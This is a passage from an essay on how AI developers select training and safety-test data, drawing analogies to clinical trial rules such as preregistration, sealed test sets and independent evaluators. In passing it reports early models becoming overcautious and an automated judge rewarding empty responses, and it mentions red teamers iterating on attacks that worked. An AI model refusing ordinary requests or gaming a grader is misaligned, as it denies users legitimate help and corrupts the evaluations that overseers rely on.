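The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, comes closest to what regulators demand of trials. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code includes a form on which developers describe how they obtained and selected their training and testing data, including how people labelled it. The form is for regulators and, in part, for companies that build on the model, and it is not public.

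A developer could fill in the form without giving enough detail for anyone to reconstruct the sampling. For example, "We selected pairs on which the reward model was uncertain" describes a method but leaves out the pool of answers, the formula, any changes during collection and the probability of selecting each pair. The code does not require these details, or require a developer to fix the selection rule before seeing the first results.

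The code asks for more from developers of the most capable models. They must define in advance the level of risk they will accept, though they can revise it later if they give reasons. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless they can't find qualified ones or the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe. Their reports to the EU's AI Office must include at least five randomly chosen examples from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more. Five examples are enough to show what a test looks like but too few to check its accuracy. If the grader wrongly marked 10% of the responses, five examples would contain at least one mistake only 41% of the time.

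System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, cover test results in more detail than how the company chose the tests. OpenAI's December 2025 card for GPT-5.2 is a useful exception. It states that the company built some of its safety tests around cases that earlier models had handled badly, and that the failure rates do not represent ordinary use.

Tests chosen this way can also exaggerate progress. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 2% of prompts, and their failures are unrelated. On a test set made from the old model's failures, the old model would fail 100% of the prompts and the new one about 2%, although they are equally safe. Two versions of the same model usually share many weaknesses, so the real distortion would be smaller. To measure progress, the developer needs prompts chosen without looking at either model's results.

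### Safeguards that are cheap to copy

The easiest safeguard is to record how the program selected each comparison. The record should include the model versions, the pool of possible pairs and the probability that the program would choose the pair it did. Storing one probability for each of Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons would take about 11 megabytes. Researchers can use the log to reweight the data later if the selection rule is partly random, and the log helps explain strange results even if the rule is not.

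Writing the rule down takes little extra work. The developer can keep it in a dated file and record each change, with a reason, before collecting the next batch. A developer that doesn't want to reveal the rule can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short code that would no longer match if someone edited it. An outside auditor could later check that the developer had not rewritten the rule to suit the results. The record shows whether each change came before or after the results, though it doesn't prevent bad changes.

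To publish failure rates, the developer needs a sealed test set, drawn at random from real use and hidden from everyone who trains the model. The set loses its value if the developer keeps using it to choose between versions. Suppose ten versions all fail on 3% of prompts, and the developer tests each on 1,000 sealed prompts. The best-looking version will show a failure rate of about 2.2% on average. The developer should therefore choose with other tests and use the sealed set once, on the model it intends to release. It will need new prompts for later models, because real use changes and the old prompts may leak into training data. Using real prompts also raises privacy problems, since they can contain personal information.

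Someone other than the training team should hold these prompts and run the test. In a large company this could be a separate group with its own manager and no bonus that depends on the release. An outside evaluator is more convincing but needs secure access to the model, which takes time to arrange. Like a monitoring committee, the evaluator can limit leaks by reporting only whether the model passed a threshold, but it must be able to report dangerous behaviour at once and in detail.

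Developers can also hide model names from the people who judge the answers. Chatbot Arena already does this until after the vote. It works less well if a model has a recognisable style, but it takes almost no effort.

### Safeguards that fit badly

A fixed protocol for collecting training data would do more harm than good. Meta capped the reward model's estimated win rate after its version 12 failed, and Anthropic added ordinary requests after its early models became too cautious. Neither company could have fully planned these corrections before seeing the results. A rule that delayed them would have made the models worse without protecting any published estimate.

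The FDA draft makes a similar allowance for exploratory trials. Companies can describe general principles for adapting instead of an exact rule, and they have more scope to see interim results, because a separate trial will usually confirm the findings. Developers can collect training data with the same freedom if a separate test follows. Without that test, a developer who reports exploratory results as a safety rate is making the same mistake as a company that treats an early-stage trial as confirmatory.

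Hiding interim results from the training team is also a poor fit for alignment work. Doctors in a trial can treat patients properly without knowing which drug is doing better, but it is hard to repair a model without seeing where it fails. Developers have to read the data to notice that a model is answering Hindi messages in English or that an automated judge is rewarding empty responses. Red teamers need to know which attacks have worked so that they can try variations.

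Strict control of false positives has little use during training either, because most decisions about which data to collect are not claims about what is true. A developer who wrongly concludes that a type of prompt is informative wastes some judgements and can correct the mistake in the next batch. A simpler check is to collect a small random batch alongside the selected one and train a separate model on an equal amount of data from each. The developer can then drop the selection rule if the selected data doesn't produce a better model.
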